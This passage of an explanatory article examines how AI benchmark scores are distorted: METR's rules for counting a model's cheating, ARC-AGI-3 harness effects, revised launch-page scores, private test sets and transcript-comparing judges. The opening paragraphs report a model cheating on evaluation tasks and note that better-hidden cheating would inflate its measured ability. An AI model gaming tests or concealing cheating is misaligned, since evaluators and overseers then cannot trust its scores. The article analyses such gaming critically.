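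METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. This keeps the task the same for every model, because each gets credit only for solving the problem within the rules. But a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly gets the same score as one that could finish only by cheating, so the result mixes ability with inclination to cheat. The result also depends on detection, since a model that hid its cheating better would appear to have a longer time horizon.

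Discarding the attempts restricts the comparison to honest work, but different models are then measured on different tasks. Sol's interval is so wide because discarding its attempts left no data on several informative long tasks. Counting the attempts as successes compares models only on outcome, because a task that takes a person many hours no longer tests many hours' work if the model can read the answer.

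The choice of rule also changes Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At more than 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both. According to Transformer, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the two longer estimates are extrapolations.

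METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judges that Sol is not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results, but OpenAI supplied those results. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### The software around the model

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays small puzzle games without instructions and must work out the rules by acting. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need. The score also depends on the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before acting.

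| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, the adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between companies, and the Provider Adapter as a measure of how well a model performs with the support its developer intended.

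OpenAI had already argued that the shared interface put its models at a disadvantage. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every move. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

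This is good evidence that the lower score understated what Sol could do. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, so the higher score is also more relevant to people who use those products. Using the same interface for every model can favour those whose training matches it, much as using the same fine-tuning settings can favour some models.

However, giving only one competitor its preferred harness is worse than either alternative. TNW reports that many accounts of Astra's launch, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but readers of the original comparison would have attributed the effect of the harness to the model.

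Better software may help Astra's competitors just as much. Strands Agents says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its own open-source harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. If this self-reported result is right, Astra's lead of more than 30 points under the shared interface disappears when both models have software that suits them, partly because neither can score above 100%.

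People remember what they were thinking from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter may be the closer match to human play. With it, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also tried a third harness in which Astra could write and run its own programs. It warns that the results from this harness measure the model and its tools together, and that the human participants had no such tools.

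Developers can also rerun a test under different conditions and publish the best result. According to TNW, *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five metrics had changed after publication. The page first gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on FrontierMath, then 78%, then 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs and configurations. Not every change favoured Astra, but a company that can choose among several runs has an advantage over one that reports its first result. Vincent Sunn Chen, an evaluation specialist, suggests that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published score.

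### Private tests and incentives

Developers often know more than evaluators about what their models can do and which tasks matter. Truong and colleagues model this as a game in which the evaluator announces how it will score models, the developer trains a model, and the evaluator scores it. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer does best by training only for those tasks. Truong and colleagues propose drawing a task at random from a private set instead, so that the developer has to prepare for any task it thinks might appear.

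Let f(θ) be the score of model θ on task f. The developer maximises

Σ π(f) · f(θ)

where π(f) is its estimate of how likely the test is to contain that task. Society would prefer a model that maximises the same sum with μ(f), the task's real importance, in place of π(f). Truong and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most 4B times the distance between π and μ, where B is the largest difference between two models' scores on any task. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If people need coding, maths and translation in the proportions 50, 30 and 20, and the developer expects 50, 40 and 10, the distance is 0.1. The loss could then be as much as 40% of B, which is not a strong guarantee.

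Keeping the test private helps here only if it changes what the developer expects. A developer who is confident that the private test covers coding and maths will neglect translation, just as they would if the test were published. Two developers with different guesses about what the test covers will also prepare differently, so a private test does not make their preparation equal.

Repeated testing gradually reveals to the developer what the evaluator cares about. If each round uses k tasks, random error in the score has a variance of roughly σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of scores between tasks. More tasks make the score more reliable but also let the developer learn this faster. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator can counter this by continually looking for neglected kinds of task and adding them. In a simulation based on MMLU-Pro exam questions, the loss kept growing when the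 evaluator never updated the test, but rose and then fell when it did. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and updating slowly, which they say is common practice.

The simulation shows that the mechanism can work for developers who behave as the theory assumes, but Truong and colleagues did not observe real developers. They acknowledge that developers' beliefs are hard to measure and that updating is slow. HELM, a large evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Private tests are also harder to audit, because outsiders can't find faulty questions in a test they can't see. Even so, TNW reports that the analysis company Artificial Analysis added more private test sets to its index to prevent gaming soon after Astra's launch.

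A buyer can also test models on its own application, which developers have little reason to train for. Results from elsewhere may not carry over. For example, *Beyond Leaderboards*, by researchers at the software company EPAM, reports that one configuration change improved a system's recognition of what users wanted by 4.6 points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 in another and had no effect in a third.

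### Judges that compare transcripts

Writing new tests takes time, so another proposal is to extract more information from old ones. Two models may both answer every question correctly but differ in how they reach the answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether a language-model judge can use those differences to predict performance on harder questions. The judge compares pairs of transcripts, which are full records of how models solved a task. The transcripts include only correct solutions to questions that the best earlier models had all solved. The paper then uses earlier models of known ability to convert the judge's choices into ability estimates.

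For 16 newer models, these estimates had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. That baseline is easy to beat when models are improving quickly, and a projection of the recent trend would have been a harder test. But simple features such as transcript length did not perform significantly better than the baseline, so the judge was probably using more than writing style.

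The method also beat the baseline on all six closed models the researchers tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies usually hide these models' reasoning, so the researchers hid it for every model in that comparison. In other tests, hiding the reasoning made coding, cybersecurity and science predictions about three to four times less accurate.

The judge was much less reliable when a new kind of model appeared. In early 2025, it underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, so an evaluator relying on it would have missed a large advance. The average squared error was 6.20 for those models and 0.24 for others released in the same period. Removing the reasoning text before judging only reduced the reasoning models' error to 3.37.

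The measure of true ability is also imperfect, because it comes from harder questions in the same collection of benchmarks. Tuning a model to those benchmarks would inflate both its predicted ability and the result used to check that prediction. The experiment did not include developers trying to influence the judge. The judge could overrate models trained to write transcripts that it scores highly, as COMET overrated translations selected by COMET.
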